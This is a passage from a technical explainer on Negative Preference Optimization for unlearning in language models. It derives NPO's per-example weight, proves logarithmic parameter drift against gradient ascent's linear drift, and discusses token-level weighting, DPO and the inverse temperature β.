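The gradient column determines the drift. If the gradient shrinks exponentially with distance, the drift grows logarithmically with time. Conversely, if s grows like (1/k) log t for some constant k, its speed is 1/(kt), which is proportional to e^(−ks). NPO's logarithmic rate therefore comes from its exponentially shrinking weight. A loss can be bounded from below and still allow much faster drift.

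At t = 100, NPO's actual drift is 29.0, not far below the general bound of 37. NPO's drift is more than twice that of −log(1 − log π_θ), a loss with no lower bound. It becomes the smaller of the two only after about t = 1,800, because with β = 0.1 NPO's weight takes a long time to become small.

### Damage under a bounded loss

Even a tight limit on the parameters would not limit the loss of ability, because the parameters that produce the forget answer also affect answers to other questions. Take the straight-line model again and add a retained question whose input vector x′ has an inner product of 0.2 with the forget input. Every unit of drift lowers the log-odds of the retained answer by 0.2. Suppose these log-odds start at 4 in the reference model, a probability of 98%. By t = 100, NPO has lowered the log-odds by 5.8 and the probability to 14%. Meanwhile, the NPO loss has fallen smoothly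 from 13.9 to 1.1. The loss −log(1 − log π_θ) would have left the retained answer at 80%, but it would also have lowered the probability of the forget answer much less.

Such damage can be large in language models. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, attribute GA's collapse to the missing bound, but when they ran NPO on TOFU, model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, using NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 58.5 to 43.7 and its instruction-following score from 99% to 0%. GA with a retain loss did about as badly, scoring 42.6 on MMLU and 0% on instruction following.

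A direct comparison by Yin and colleagues on TOFU's 10% task doesn't consistently favor the bounded loss either. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, model utility was 0.470 after GA plus a retain loss and 0.300 after NPO, though NPO suppressed the forget answers somewhat more. With the 8-billion-parameter model, which they scored with a different evaluator, both utilities were close to zero, at 0.001 for GA plus a retain loss and 0.074 for NPO. These runs differ in more than their loss functions, so they are weak evidence of how much the lower bound helps, but they show that a model can lose most of its measured utility while its forget loss stays bounded.

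The recent paper *BLADE* also attributes preventing collapse partly to a lower bound on the loss. Its loss is based on the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and a proposition in the paper bounds it from both below and above. The same proposition separately bounds the gradient, and the paper's explanation also relies on another result about which predictions the loss makes uncertain.

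## The weight that shrinks as forgetting proceeds

NPO's slow drift comes from the weight W that multiplies gradient ascent's gradient. To derive W, take one forget example. Its NPO loss depends on the parameters only through the log-ratio R = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x):

ℓ(R) = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βR))

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of two factors:

∇_θ ℓ = ℓ′(R) × ∇_θ R

For the first factor, the derivative of e^(βR) with respect to R is βe^(βR), and this β cancels the one in 2/β:

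ℓ′(R) = (2/β) × βe^(βR)/(1 + e^(βR)) = 2e^(βR)/(1 + e^(βR)) = 2σ(βR)

For the second factor, the reference model is frozen, so log π_ref(y|x) has no gradient and ∇_θ R equals ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), which is the GA gradient. Averaging over the forget set gives

∇_θ L_NPO = average over the forget set of W ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), with W = 2σ(βR)

Since e^(βR) is (π_θ/π_ref)^β, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by π_ref^β gives the form that Zhang and colleagues use:

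W = 2π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

The reference model affects the gradient only through W. On a single example, an NPO step therefore points in the same direction as a GA step and differs only in length. When a step averages over several examples, each example's gradient has its own W, so the step can point in a different direction from GA's.

Because of this, NPO can run as gradient ascent with a changing weight on each example. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* writes it as the average of W log π_θ(y|x), where the software treats W as a constant when it differentiates. That instruction matters. If the software differentiated W as well, the gradient on an example would be

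W × (1 + β(1 − W/2) log π_θ(y|x)) × ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)

The bracket contains a negative term that grows in magnitude as the answer becomes less probable. The 50-token answer from earlier starts with a log-probability of about −5.3. With β = 0.1, the bracket turns negative once the log-probability falls below about −14, and training would then start to restore the answer.

### How W changes with the log-ratio

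W is 1 at the first step, where NPO matches gradient ascent. As an answer becomes less probable, R and W both fall, and W approaches zero without reaching it. W is one half when (π_θ/π_ref)^β equals 1/3, at which point the answer is 3^(1/β) times less probable than it was at the start. That factor is 3 for β = 1 and 59,049 for β = 0.1. Once W is small, it is close to 2e^(βR), so it becomes ten times smaller each time R falls by another 2.3/β.

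| R | How much less probable the answer is than at the start | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 times | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −5 | 148 times | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| −20 | About 500 million times | 0.24 | 0.000000004 |
| −100 | About 10^43 times | 0.00009 | Effectively 0 |

With β = 1, an answer that has become 148 times less probable (R = −5) receives about a seventy-fifth of the push that GA would give it. With β = 0.1, it still receives about three quarters of GA's push, and an answer that has become 500 million times less probable receives about a quarter. These drops in probability are less extreme than they look because they apply to whole answers. In a 50-token answer, a 148-fold drop means that each token has lost only about a tenth of its probability on average. In training runs on TOFU, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* found that the average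 weight fell rapidly from 1 toward 0.

W can also rise above 1. An update on one forget answer, or on the retain set, may make another forget answer more probable than it was at the start. That answer's R is then positive and its W lies between 1 and 2, so NPO pushes it down up to twice as hard as GA would. NPO is gentler than GA only on answers that are less probable than they were at the start. The weights at R and −R always add up to 2.

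*CUNO* calls the shrinking weight W "self-dampening" and describes it as a direct consequence of the bounded loss. In NPO, the loss on an example equals −(2/β) log(1 − W/2), so the loss and the weight determine each other. When W is small, the loss is about W/β. But this relationship comes from NPO's particular formula, and other bounded losses can have weights that shrink much more slowly.

The softmax classifier shows how W corrects the constant push. For an example that starts at a probability of 0.9, the gradients on the true class's parameters have these sizes, as multiples of ‖x‖:

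| p | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.0022 |

With β = 1, NPO's gradient is largest when the answer's probability is about 0.4. It shrinks as the probability falls further, much as the gradient in ordinary training shrinks once the model has learned an example. With β = 0.1, the gradient levels off at a magnitude of around 0.8 and then declines slowly. After the probability has fallen 900-fold, it is still two thirds the size of GA's. For a one-token answer like this one, a β of 0.1 therefore provides little protection until the answer is extremely improbable.

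### One weight for the whole answer

R compares the probabilities of complete answers, so each answer has a single W. Written as a sum over the answer's tokens, the NPO gradient is

W × (∇_θ log π_θ(y_1|x) + … + ∇_θ log π_θ(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}))

W scales the gradient terms of all tokens in an answer by the same amount. It changes how much one answer counts relative to another, but the tokens within an answer contribute in the same proportions as under GA.

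All the tokens of an answer share the weight W, which matters because usually only a few of them reveal anything. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, object that methods such as NPO apply the same pressure to punctuation and articles as to the tokens that carry the fact. This is true of W but not of the whole gradient, because each token's term also has its own factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token given the ones before it. A comma that the model predicts with a probability of 0.999 therefore receives almost no push on its own logit.

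A short example shows what a shared weight can miss. Suppose the forget set contains a question about where an invented author was born, with the answer "She was born in Lisbon", and that each word is one token. The reference model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.9 and each of the four ordinary words 0.98. Training could make the whole answer 1,000 times less probable in very different ways. Model A has forgotten the city and kept the sentence, while model B has done the reverse. With β = 1, the weights are:

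| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Lisbon" | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Probability of each ordinary word | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| R for the whole answer | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| NPO's W, shared by all five tokens | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separate weight for "Lisbon" | 0.002 | 1 |
| Separate weight for each ordinary word | 1 | 0.30 |

Given the question and "She was born in", model B still continues with "Lisbon" 90% of the time, but NPO now does little to lower that probability. The push on the logit of "Lisbon" is W(1 − p), or 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, compared with 0.1 under GA.

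The last two rows use a token-level weight from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, which applies NPO's formula to each token separately:

W_t = 2p_t^β/(p_t^β + q_t^β)

Here p_t is the token's current probability and q_t its probability under the reference model, both conditional on the preceding tokens. In model B, "Lisbon" keeps its full weight because its probability has not changed. In model A its weight falls to 0.002, but the four ordinary words keep a weight of 1, although there is no need to forget them. A token-level weight depends on how far the token's probability has moved, not on whether the token carries the fact. Wu and Zhou make the same point about weights based on the model's confidence, and they separately score how much each token depends on the knowledge to be removed.

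Model B is an extreme case, but the factor 1 − p makes a milder version plausible. At the first step W is 1, so a name memorized with a probability of 0.998 gets a push of 0.002 on its logit, while an article such as "the" with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7. The wording of an answer is often less certain than the fact in it, since many sentences can state the same fact. The wording can therefore account for much of the early fall in R, and so in W.

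*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports token probabilities before and after unlearning the Harry Potter books, and some of them fit this pattern. NPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the probability of "a" by 53%, from a starting value of 0.30, and of "the" by 38%, from 0.58. "Snape" started at 0.998 and lost less than 1%, and the first piece of "McGonagall" became very slightly more probable. But a piece of "Voldemort" that started at 0.996 fell almost to zero, and the ordinary word "name", which started at 0.34, lost only 3%. A token's starting probability clearly isn't the only influence on how much its probability changes. Updates from other passages also affect the change, and the measurements cover only 29 tokens that the researchers labeled by hand. When training on the raw text of the books, they used passages of 2,048 tokens, so a single W applied to several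 pages of names and ordinary words.

### The weight in direct preference optimization

DPO also has a weight that changes during training, but it depends on two answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Multiplied by 2/β to match NPO's scale, it is

V × (∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x)), with V = 2σ(βR(y_l) − βR(y_w))

V depends on the margin between the two log-ratios. It is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and small once the preferred answer is well ahead. If R(y_w) stays at zero, V equals W, as it should if NPO is DPO with an imaginary opponent whose probability never changes. Otherwise the two weights can differ considerably. With β = 0.1:

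| R of the rejected answer | R of the preferred answer | NPO's W | DPO's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| −20 | −20 | 0.24 | 1 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.24 | 1.46 |

In the second row, DPO's weight has lost most of its initial value even though the rejected answer is as probable as it was at the start. That is fine for ranking answers, but in unlearning it would leave the memorized text in place. In the third row, both answers have become 500 million times less probable, yet DPO's weight is still at its initial value because the margin between them hasn't changed. In the last row, it is higher than at the start. NPO's weight depends only on how far the forget answer's probability has fallen, so it keeps shrinking in cases where DPO's weight would not.

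Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight from DPO. The resulting objective raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) at constant strength, much as removing W from NPO leaves gradient ascent. A model they trained this way to summarize Reddit posts produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed the failure to unconstrained likelihood minimization and left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons, though they kept it in a simpler experiment on the sentiment of movie reviews. They printed only two of the failed summaries, so the evidence is limited, but the model collapsed even though it was also training on good answers.

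## The proof that drift is logarithmic and not linear

As an answer's log-probability falls, NPO's weight W shrinks exponentially, which makes the drift logarithmic in the straight-line model. But a real forget set has many examples, an update on one also changes the others, and training takes finite steps rather than moving continuously. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift remains logarithmic despite both complications in a two-label logistic classifier, where gradient ascent drifts linearly. Their Theorem 2 is much stronger than the square-root bound that follows from the loss's floor alone.

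### The assumptions and the result

The classifier has a single parameter vector θ and gives label 1 the probability σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where ⟨x, θ⟩ is the inner product of the input and the parameters. This inner product is the model's logit, which equals the log-odds of label 1. The forget set has n_f examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and each input has d dimensions. The proof needs the following:

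- There are no more forget examples than dimensions (n_f ≤ d), and the matrix XXᵀ, which lists the inner products between all pairs of forget inputs, is invertible. No forget input is then a weighted sum of the others.
- The starting parameters have a length of at most B_θ, and every input has a length between two positive constants, b_x and B_x.
- Any two forget inputs are nearly orthogonal: the size of their inner product is at most C_0/n_f, for a small constant C_0.
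- Training uses plain gradient descent on the whole forget set, with a fixed step size η. For NPO, η is at most 1.
- The loss has no retain term. (Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyze logistic regression with correlated forget and retain data, a case that this theorem leaves out.)

Under these assumptions, the drift after t steps satisfies

GA: C_1 ηt/√n_f ≤ drift ≤ C_2 ηt/√n_f

NPO: (√n_f/β) log(1 + C_a ηt/n_f) ≤ drift ≤ (√n_f/β) log(1 + C_b ηt/n_f)

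The constants depend on B_θ, b_x and B_x, and for NPO also on β, but not on t, n_f or d.

Zhang and colleagues measure drift with the XᵀX norm, which for a vector v is √(vᵀXᵀXv), the ordinary length of Xv. If v is the change in the parameters since the start, the entries of Xv are the changes in the logits of the forget examples. The drift is therefore the square root of the sum of squared logit changes. If there are four forget examples and each one's logit has changed by 5, the drift is 10.

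### One forget example

With a single forget example, the proof is short. Let the input have length 1, and let p be the probability of the label that the model should forget, with starting value p_0. Write z for the change in this label's log-odds since the start, so that z begins at zero and becomes negative. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)x for label 1 and −(1 − p)x for label 0. Under gradient flow, where t stands for the step size times the number of steps, this gives

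GA: z′ = −(1 − p)

NPO: z′ = −W(1 − p)

Once the model has mostly forgotten the label, 1 − p is close to 1. Gradient ascent then lowers the log-odds at a constant speed, so z is about −t. Under NPO, W is by then roughly proportional to e^(βz), and the equation becomes

z′ = −c e^(βz)

for some positive constant c. To solve it, let u = e^(−βz). By the chain rule, u′ = −βz′u = cβ, so u grows at a constant rate. It starts at 1, which gives u = 1 + cβt and therefore

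z = −(1/β) log(1 + cβt)

With c = 1, the changes in log-odds are:

| Method | z at t = 100 | z at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GA | −100 | −10,000 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | −24 | −69 |
| NPO, β = 1 | −4.6 | −9.2 |

In the long run, training ten times longer lowers NPO's log-odds by another 2.3/β, which is 23 for β = 0.1 and 2.3 for β = 1. Early in training, NPO and GA hardly differ, because log(1 + cβt) is close to cβt when cβt is small. With β = 0.1, NPO has reached −0.95 at t = 1, and GA has reached −1.

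Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's divergence as "exponentially slower" than GA's. The phrase makes most sense as a statement about the time needed to reach a given depth D, meaning z = −D. GA needs a time of about D. Solving the NPO formula for t gives (e^(βD) − 1)/(cβ). With c = 1, the times are:

| Depth D | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 147 |
| 20 | 20 | 64 | 485 million |
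| 50 | 50 | 1,474 | About 5 × 10^21 |

NPO with β = 0.1 takes only 30% longer than GA to reach a depth of 5, where the label's odds have already fallen by a factor of 148. The exponential matters once βD is well above 1.

### Making the one-example argument exact

The equation z′ = −c e^(βz) is approximate, because W is not exactly proportional to e^(βz) and 1 − p is not exactly 1. The proof therefore bounds the true speed above and below by multiples of e^(βz).

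The weight is

W = 2(p/p_0)^β/(1 + (p/p_0)^β)

While p is below p_0, the denominator lies between 1 and 2, so W lies between (p/p_0)^β and 2(p/p_0)^β. The formula for the logistic function then shows that p/p_0 lies between e^z and e^z/(1 − p_0). The remaining factor, 1 − p, lies between 1 − p_0 and 1. Multiplying these bounds gives

(1 − p_0) e^(βz) ≤ W(1 − p) ≤ 2(1 − p_0)^(−β) e^(βz)

The true z therefore stays between two solutions of the simple equation, one with c = 1 − p_0 and the other with c = 2(1 − p_0)^(−β). This follows from the comparison theorem for differential equations. If two curves start at the same point and one always falls at least as fast as the other would at the same height, the first never rises above the second.

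For a label with a starting probability of 0.9, the exact equations give these depths (−z), shown here between the two bounds:

| Method | Time | Lower bound on depth | Exact depth | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 100 | 10 | 91 | 100 |
| GA | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,991 | 10,000 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 100 | 6.9 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 10,000 | 46.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 100 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
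| NPO, β = 1 | 10,000 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

(The GA bounds come from 1 − p alone, which lies between 0.1 and 1.)

NPO's exact depth is close to the upper bound because the lower bound keeps using the starting value of 1 − p, 0.1, long after 1 − p has risen to nearly 1. This looseness matters little because changing c shifts the logarithmic curve by only a limited amount. The gap between NPO's two bounds never exceeds (1/β) log(c_high/c_low), where c_low and c_high are the two values of c. For β = 0.1, this limit is about 32 however long training runs, whereas the gap for GA grows in proportion to time.

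### Many examples at once

When there are several forget examples, we can multiply every input whose label is 0 by −1 and treat all the labels as 1. This doesn't change the lengths of the inputs or the absolute values of their inner products. Let z_i be the change in the log-odds of example i.

Each example's gradient is a multiple of its own input, so every update is a weighted sum of the forget inputs. The parameters can therefore move only within the span of those inputs, and the n_f values z_i describe the whole change in the model. One step changes them as follows:

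z_i ← z_i − (η/n_f) × [‖x_i‖² W_i(1 − p_i) + sum over j ≠ i of ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ W_j(1 − p_j)]

For GA, every W is 1. The factor 1/n_f comes from averaging the loss over the forget set. Inside the brackets, the first term is example i's effect on itself, and the sum is the interference from the other examples. Without the sum, each example would follow the one-example equation.

For GA, the near-orthogonality assumption controls the interference directly. At the start, no logit is larger than B_x B_θ in size, so every 1 − p_i is at least

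q = 1/(1 + e^(B_x B_θ))

Each example's own term is then at least b_x² q. The interference has n_f − 1 terms of size at most C_0/n_f, so it totals less than C_0. Choosing C_0 = b_x² q/2 ensures that interference changes an example's push by at most half. Each z_i therefore falls at every step, by at least (η/n_f) × b_x² q/2 and at most (η/n_f) × 3B_x²/2. As the log-odds fall, 1 − p_i rises, so the same limits hold at every later step. After t steps, every z_i has fallen by between two constant multiples of ηt/n_f. Summing the squares of these n_f changes and taking the square root gives the linear rate, ηt/√n_f.

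(The same choice of C_0 makes the assumption that XXᵀ is invertible redundant. Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ exceeds the total size of the other entries in its row, and a matrix with that property always has an inverse. It follows that n_f ≤ d as well.)

### Keeping the weights comparable

The proof for NPO needs one more idea because the weights W can differ between examples. Suppose W is 0.001 for one example and 1 for another, and their inner product is 0.01. With inputs of length 1 and both probabilities near zero, the first example's own push is 0.001, but the interference from the second is 0.01, ten times as large. However small the limit on the inner products, a large enough ratio between the weights would make the interference exceed the example's own push.

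Zhang and colleagues rule this out by induction. They assume that up to step t, every z_i has stayed between two logarithmic curves:

−(1/β) log(1 + C_b ηt/n_f) ≤ z_i ≤ −(1/β) log(1 + C_a ηt/n_f)

Then every e^(βz_i) lies between 1/(1 + C_b ηt/n_f) and 1/(1 + C_a ηt/n_f). The largest of these values is at most C_b/C_a times the smallest, and this bound does not depend on t. As in the one-example case, each W_i lies between constant multiples of e^(βz_i), so the weights also stay within a constant factor of one another. If C_0 is small enough, the interference stays below half of each example's own push. The next step therefore lowers z_i by an amount between two constant multiples of (η/n_f) e^(βz_i). Comparison with the two differential equations shows that z_i is still between the curves at step t + 1.

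The curves are needed to control the interference, and the interference affects the curves, but setting the constants in order avoids circularity. The two curves already allow for interference of up to half of each push, and C_0 is chosen last, small enough to keep the interference within that allowance.

The NPO argument requires a very small C_0. With inputs of length 1, starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and small steps, the GA argument works with C_0 = 0.05. Following the constants through the NPO argument gives about 0.00026 for β = 0.1 and 0.000004 for β = 1. For 200 forget examples and β = 0.1, no two inputs could then have an inner product above about 1.3 millionths. The proof needs these limits, but the drift probably stays logarithmic under looser ones. For instance, if interference pushes an example's log-odds back up, its W rises and its own updates push the log-odds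 down harder.

### The step size and a missing factor of two

The comparison with differential equations also explains why NPO needs a limit on the step size. In the continuous equation, the push weakens as z falls, but gradient descent computes W before each step, so the push stays the same throughout the step. A finite step therefore lowers z further than the equation with the same constant would. If a step lowers z by at most S, the push should have weakened by a factor of at most e^(βS) by the end, so multiplying the upper constant by e^(βS) covers the difference. The condition η ≤ 1 keeps S bounded, and therefore this factor too.

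Without such a limit, the logarithmic bound could fail immediately. At the first step W is 1, so NPO moves as far as gradient ascent. With one example, a starting probability of 0.9 and a step size of 1,000, the first step lowers the log-odds by 100. For β = 1, the upper bound in the table above allows a drop of only 9.9 at the corresponding time. W falls close to zero only after this step.

The proof's appendix defines W as π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β), omitting the factor of 2 used in the main text. This slip is harmless because the factor 1/β in front of the logarithm stays the same, and the theorem leaves the constants inside the logarithm unspecified. Halving W has the same effect as halving c, which reduces the depth by at most (log 2)/β at any time. In the simple equation with β = 0.1 and t = 10,000, the depth is 76.0 with c = 2 and 69.1 with c = 1.

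### What logarithmic drift implies for other inputs

The XᵀX norm covers only the forget examples, while catastrophic collapse concerns everything else that the model does. In this classifier, near-orthogonality provides a link between the two. It keeps all the eigenvalues of XXᵀ between b_x²/2 and 3B_x²/2, so the ordinary distance between the current and the starting parameters satisfies

drift/(B_x √1.5) ≤ ‖θ − θ_init‖ ≤ √2 × drift/b_x

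The parameters' distance from initialization, ‖θ − θ_init‖, therefore also grows linearly under GA and logarithmically under NPO. The logit of any other input x′ changes by ⟨x′, θ − θ_init⟩, which is at most ‖x′‖ times this distance, so under NPO the damage to any retained example can grow at most logarithmically, even without a retain loss. Under GA, if x′ overlaps with one forget input and is orthogonal to the rest, its logit can move at a constant speed indefinitely.

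NPO's drift can still be large even though it grows logarithmically, because many small changes add up and contribute a factor of √n_f. For example, if 200 orthogonal forget inputs of length 1 each reach z_i = −24, as in the first table, the total drift is √200 × 24, or about 339. If a retained input of length 1 pointed in the same direction as the combined change, its logit would move by the full 339. Most inputs overlap far less with the forget set, but an overlap of 2% of the maximum would still move the logit by almost 7, enough to turn a probability of 98% into about 5%.

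### The same logarithm in ordinary training

The logarithm has a close relative in the theory of ordinary classifiers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained on linearly separable data, where some parameter vector classifies every example correctly. Scaling such a vector up makes the predictions more confident and the loss smaller, so the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values. They proved that gradient descent then follows

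θ(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows no faster than log log t

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the logit, with its sign set so that positive values are correct.

Unlearning with NPO resembles training on the opposite labels. When the margin u in favor of the opposite label is large, the slope of NPO's loss shrinks like e^(−βu). Soudry and colleagues assume an exponential tail like this one and separable data. The data are separable when XXᵀ is invertible, because some choice of parameters then produces any desired set of logits on the forget examples, including one that gets every opposite label right. Rescaling their formula to a tail with rate β shows that the parameters grow like (1/β) ŵ log t. If the forget inputs are orthogonal, ŵ gives each of them a margin of exactly 1, so each log-odds falls like (1/β) log t, the same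 rate as in Theorem 2.

Soudry and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite apply to NPO. If it did, near-orthogonality would be unnecessary. The theorem assumes that the slope of the loss does not vanish when a prediction is very wrong. In unlearning, a prediction is very wrong when the model is still very sure of the original label, and there the factor 1 − p makes NPO's slope approach zero. If the original label has a probability of 0.9999, the slope is only 0.0001 at the first step. The theorem also assumes the same loss function for every example, while NPO's loss depends on each example's starting probability. Zhang and colleagues' proof avoids the first problem by bounding the starting logits and showing that every forget label's log-odds fall from the first step on.

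The logarithm also has the same source in both papers, the exponential tail. Soudry and colleagues first show that a smooth, decreasing loss with a lower bound converges to its lower limit while the parameters go to infinity. They obtain the logarithmic rate only after adding the assumption about the exponential tail.

### A simulation outside the theorem's assumptions

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Their classifier applied a logistic model to 128 fixed random features of each input, so training changed only 128 parameters. With more forget examples than parameters, XXᵀ has no inverse, so Theorem 2 does not cover this case.

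The results were nevertheless broadly consistent with the theorem. In the version where the forget and retain inputs had different averages, GA's predictions on the retain set kept moving away from those of the retrained model during 2,000 steps, with or without a retain loss. With NPO plus a retain loss, the distance increased slowly and then stabilized, even though NPO's learning rate was ten times as high as GA's. The theorem predicts the slow increase but not the leveling off, since a logarithm keeps growing. The retain loss probably explains the leveling off, and DPO with a retain loss also stabilized.

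### A bound that misses the logarithm

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, analyze the same logistic model but do not recover the logarithmic rate. Their method, influence-guided machine unlearning, is gradient ascent with a weight on each forget example based on an estimate of how much that example influences the model. To compare it with GA and NPO, they prove upper bounds on the drift after t steps, each of which uses one randomly chosen example. In the XᵀX norm, the bounds have the form

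drift² ≤ η² λ² n t² × (largest weight)²

where n is the number of examples and λ is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The weight is 1 for GA. Taking the square root gives a bound that is linear in t for all three methods.

The logarithm disappears because the derivation treats NPO's W as a fixed number for each example. With a fixed weight w, the one-example equation is z′ = −w(1 − p), which is gradient ascent at a lower learning rate, so the drift is linear. NPO's drift slows only because W falls during training. The bound also doesn't show that NPO drifts less than GA. Every W equals 1 at the first step, so a fixed value that bounds W throughout training must be at least 1, which makes NPO's bound no smaller than GA's.

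The bound is also loose for GA, because it allows each of the n examples to receive all t updates, although the examples share those updates. If the inputs are orthogonal and of length 1, and training visits them equally often, the drift under GA is at most ηt/√n, while the bound gives ηt√n. For 200 examples, the bound is 200 times too large. None of this contradicts Theorem 2, because an upper bound of order t is compatible with logarithmic growth. Only a lower bound could show that GA drifts linearly, and Zhang and colleagues prove one.

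Fan and colleagues also used NPO to make an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Averaged over the ten classes, test accuracy was 85.8% after NPO, 72.4% after GA, and 94.4% after retraining. They tuned the learning rates separately and trained NPO for about twice as many passes through the data, so NPO's advantage does not come from shorter training. But in one run they tracked, accuracy on the forgotten class dropped quickly to 2.4% and then stabilized, while overall test accuracy kept falling, from 92.0% to 85.9%, which shows that NPO continued to change the network after the forgetting was nearly complete.

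## The inverse temperature β

Theorem 2 holds for every positive β, but β determines how long NPO behaves like gradient ascent before it slows down. NPO turns into gradient ascent as β goes to zero, and as β goes to infinity, unlearning stops almost as soon as it starts. The name "inverse temperature" comes from statistical physics, where β is one divided by the temperature, so a small β means a high temperature. Some papers, including *Simplicity Prevails* by Fan and colleagues, call β itself the temperature.

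### Small β

Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that for any fixed parameters θ, as β → 0,

L_NPO(θ) − (2/β) log 2 → L_GA(θ) − average over the forget set of log π_ref(y|x)

∇_θ L_NPO(θ) → ∇_θ L_GA(θ)

The subtraction is necessary because the NPO loss starts at (2/β) log 2, which grows without limit as β goes to zero. Neither this constant nor the average of log π_ref affects training.

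For the proof, take one forget example with log-ratio R and move the constant inside the logarithm:

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)) − (2/β) log 2 = (2/β) log(1 + (e^(βR) − 1)/2)

When u is small, both log(1 + u) and e^u − 1 are close to u. With R fixed, βR goes to zero as β does, so the right-hand side has the same limit as (2/β) × βR/2, which is R. Averaging R over the forget set gives the first line of the proposition. The second line follows because the weight W = 2σ(βR) tends to 2σ(0) = 1, so each example's gradient tends to its GA gradient.

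An exact formula shows how good the approximation is. Since 1 + e^u = 2e^(u/2) cosh(u/2), where cosh(v) = (e^v + e^(−v))/2,

(2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)) = (2/β) log 2 + R + (2/β) log cosh(βR/2)

Apart from constants, the last term is the only difference between the NPO and GA losses. It is between 0 and βR²/4. With β = 0.1, it is 0.6 at R = −5, so NPO's loss has fallen by 4.4 and GA's by 5. At R = −20 it is 8.7, so NPO's loss has fallen by only 11.3 and GA's by 20. However small β is, the difference becomes large if R keeps falling.

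Zhang and colleagues also saw the convergence in their simulated classification task. They plotted each model's distance from the retrained model on the forget set against its distance on the retain set, and NPO's path approached GA's as they lowered β. They mention that deleting the 1 inside NPO's logarithm also turns NPO into GA. The loss becomes (2/β) × βR = 2R, so the gradient is twice GA's.

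### Large β

The exact formula also gives the opposite limit. For large |v|, log cosh(v) is close to |v| − log 2, so as β → ∞ the last term tends to |R|. The constant (2/β) log 2 goes to zero, and the loss on an example tends to

R + |R| = 2 max(R, 0)

This is zero for every answer that is no more probable than it was at the start. The weight W goes to 0 for negative R, goes to 2 for positive R, and stays at 1 for R = 0.

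Training starts at R = 0, so the first step is the same as GA's. If that step makes the answer less probable, the gradient on the example vanishes, so the size of the step determines how much the model forgets. If the answer later rises above its starting probability, the NPO term pushes it back down at twice GA's strength. In this limit, the loss mostly keeps the model from memorizing the answer more strongly than before.

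At any finite β, forgetting slows but never stops. In the straight-line model from the discussion of bounded losses, where log π_θ(y|x) falls by one for each unit of drift, an answer under β = 10 is 2.1 times less probable at t = 100 than at the start, and 3.4 times less probable at t = 10,000.

### The order of the two limits

In the same model, the drift s under NPO satisfies s + (e^(βs) − 1)/β = 2t. Multiplying by β gives

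βs + e^(βs) − 1 = 2βt

so βs depends only on the product βt. Gradient ascent drifts by t in the same time. NPO's drift as a share of GA's is s/t, or βs/(βt), which also depends only on βt:

| βt | NPO's drift as a share of GA's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.76% |

The share goes to zero as t goes to infinity with β fixed, but to 100% as β goes to zero with t fixed, so the two limits cannot be exchanged. The same is true of Theorem 2, because both constants inside the logarithms in Zhang and colleagues' proof contain a factor of β. For fixed t, (1/β) log(1 + βKt) tends to Kt as β goes to zero, so the logarithmic bounds become linear in t.

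Drift is logarithmic for every positive β, but this doesn't protect a run that ends before the drift slows much. With β = 0.001, a run that ends at t = 100 has βt = 0.1 and drifts 98% as far as gradient ascent.

One way to mark the start of the slowdown is the point where W falls to 0.1. Setting 2σ(βR) = 0.1 gives βR = −log 19, so R = −2.94/β:

| β | R at which W = 0.1 | How much less probable the answer is than at the start | Time to reach this point in the straight-line model |
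|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −58.9 | About 4 × 10^25 times | 209 |
| 0.1 | −29.4 | About 6 trillion times | 105 |
| 0.5 | −5.9 | 361 times | 21 |
| 1 | −2.9 | 19 times | 10.5 |

At every β, gradient ascent would reach the same log-ratio about 3.6 times sooner.

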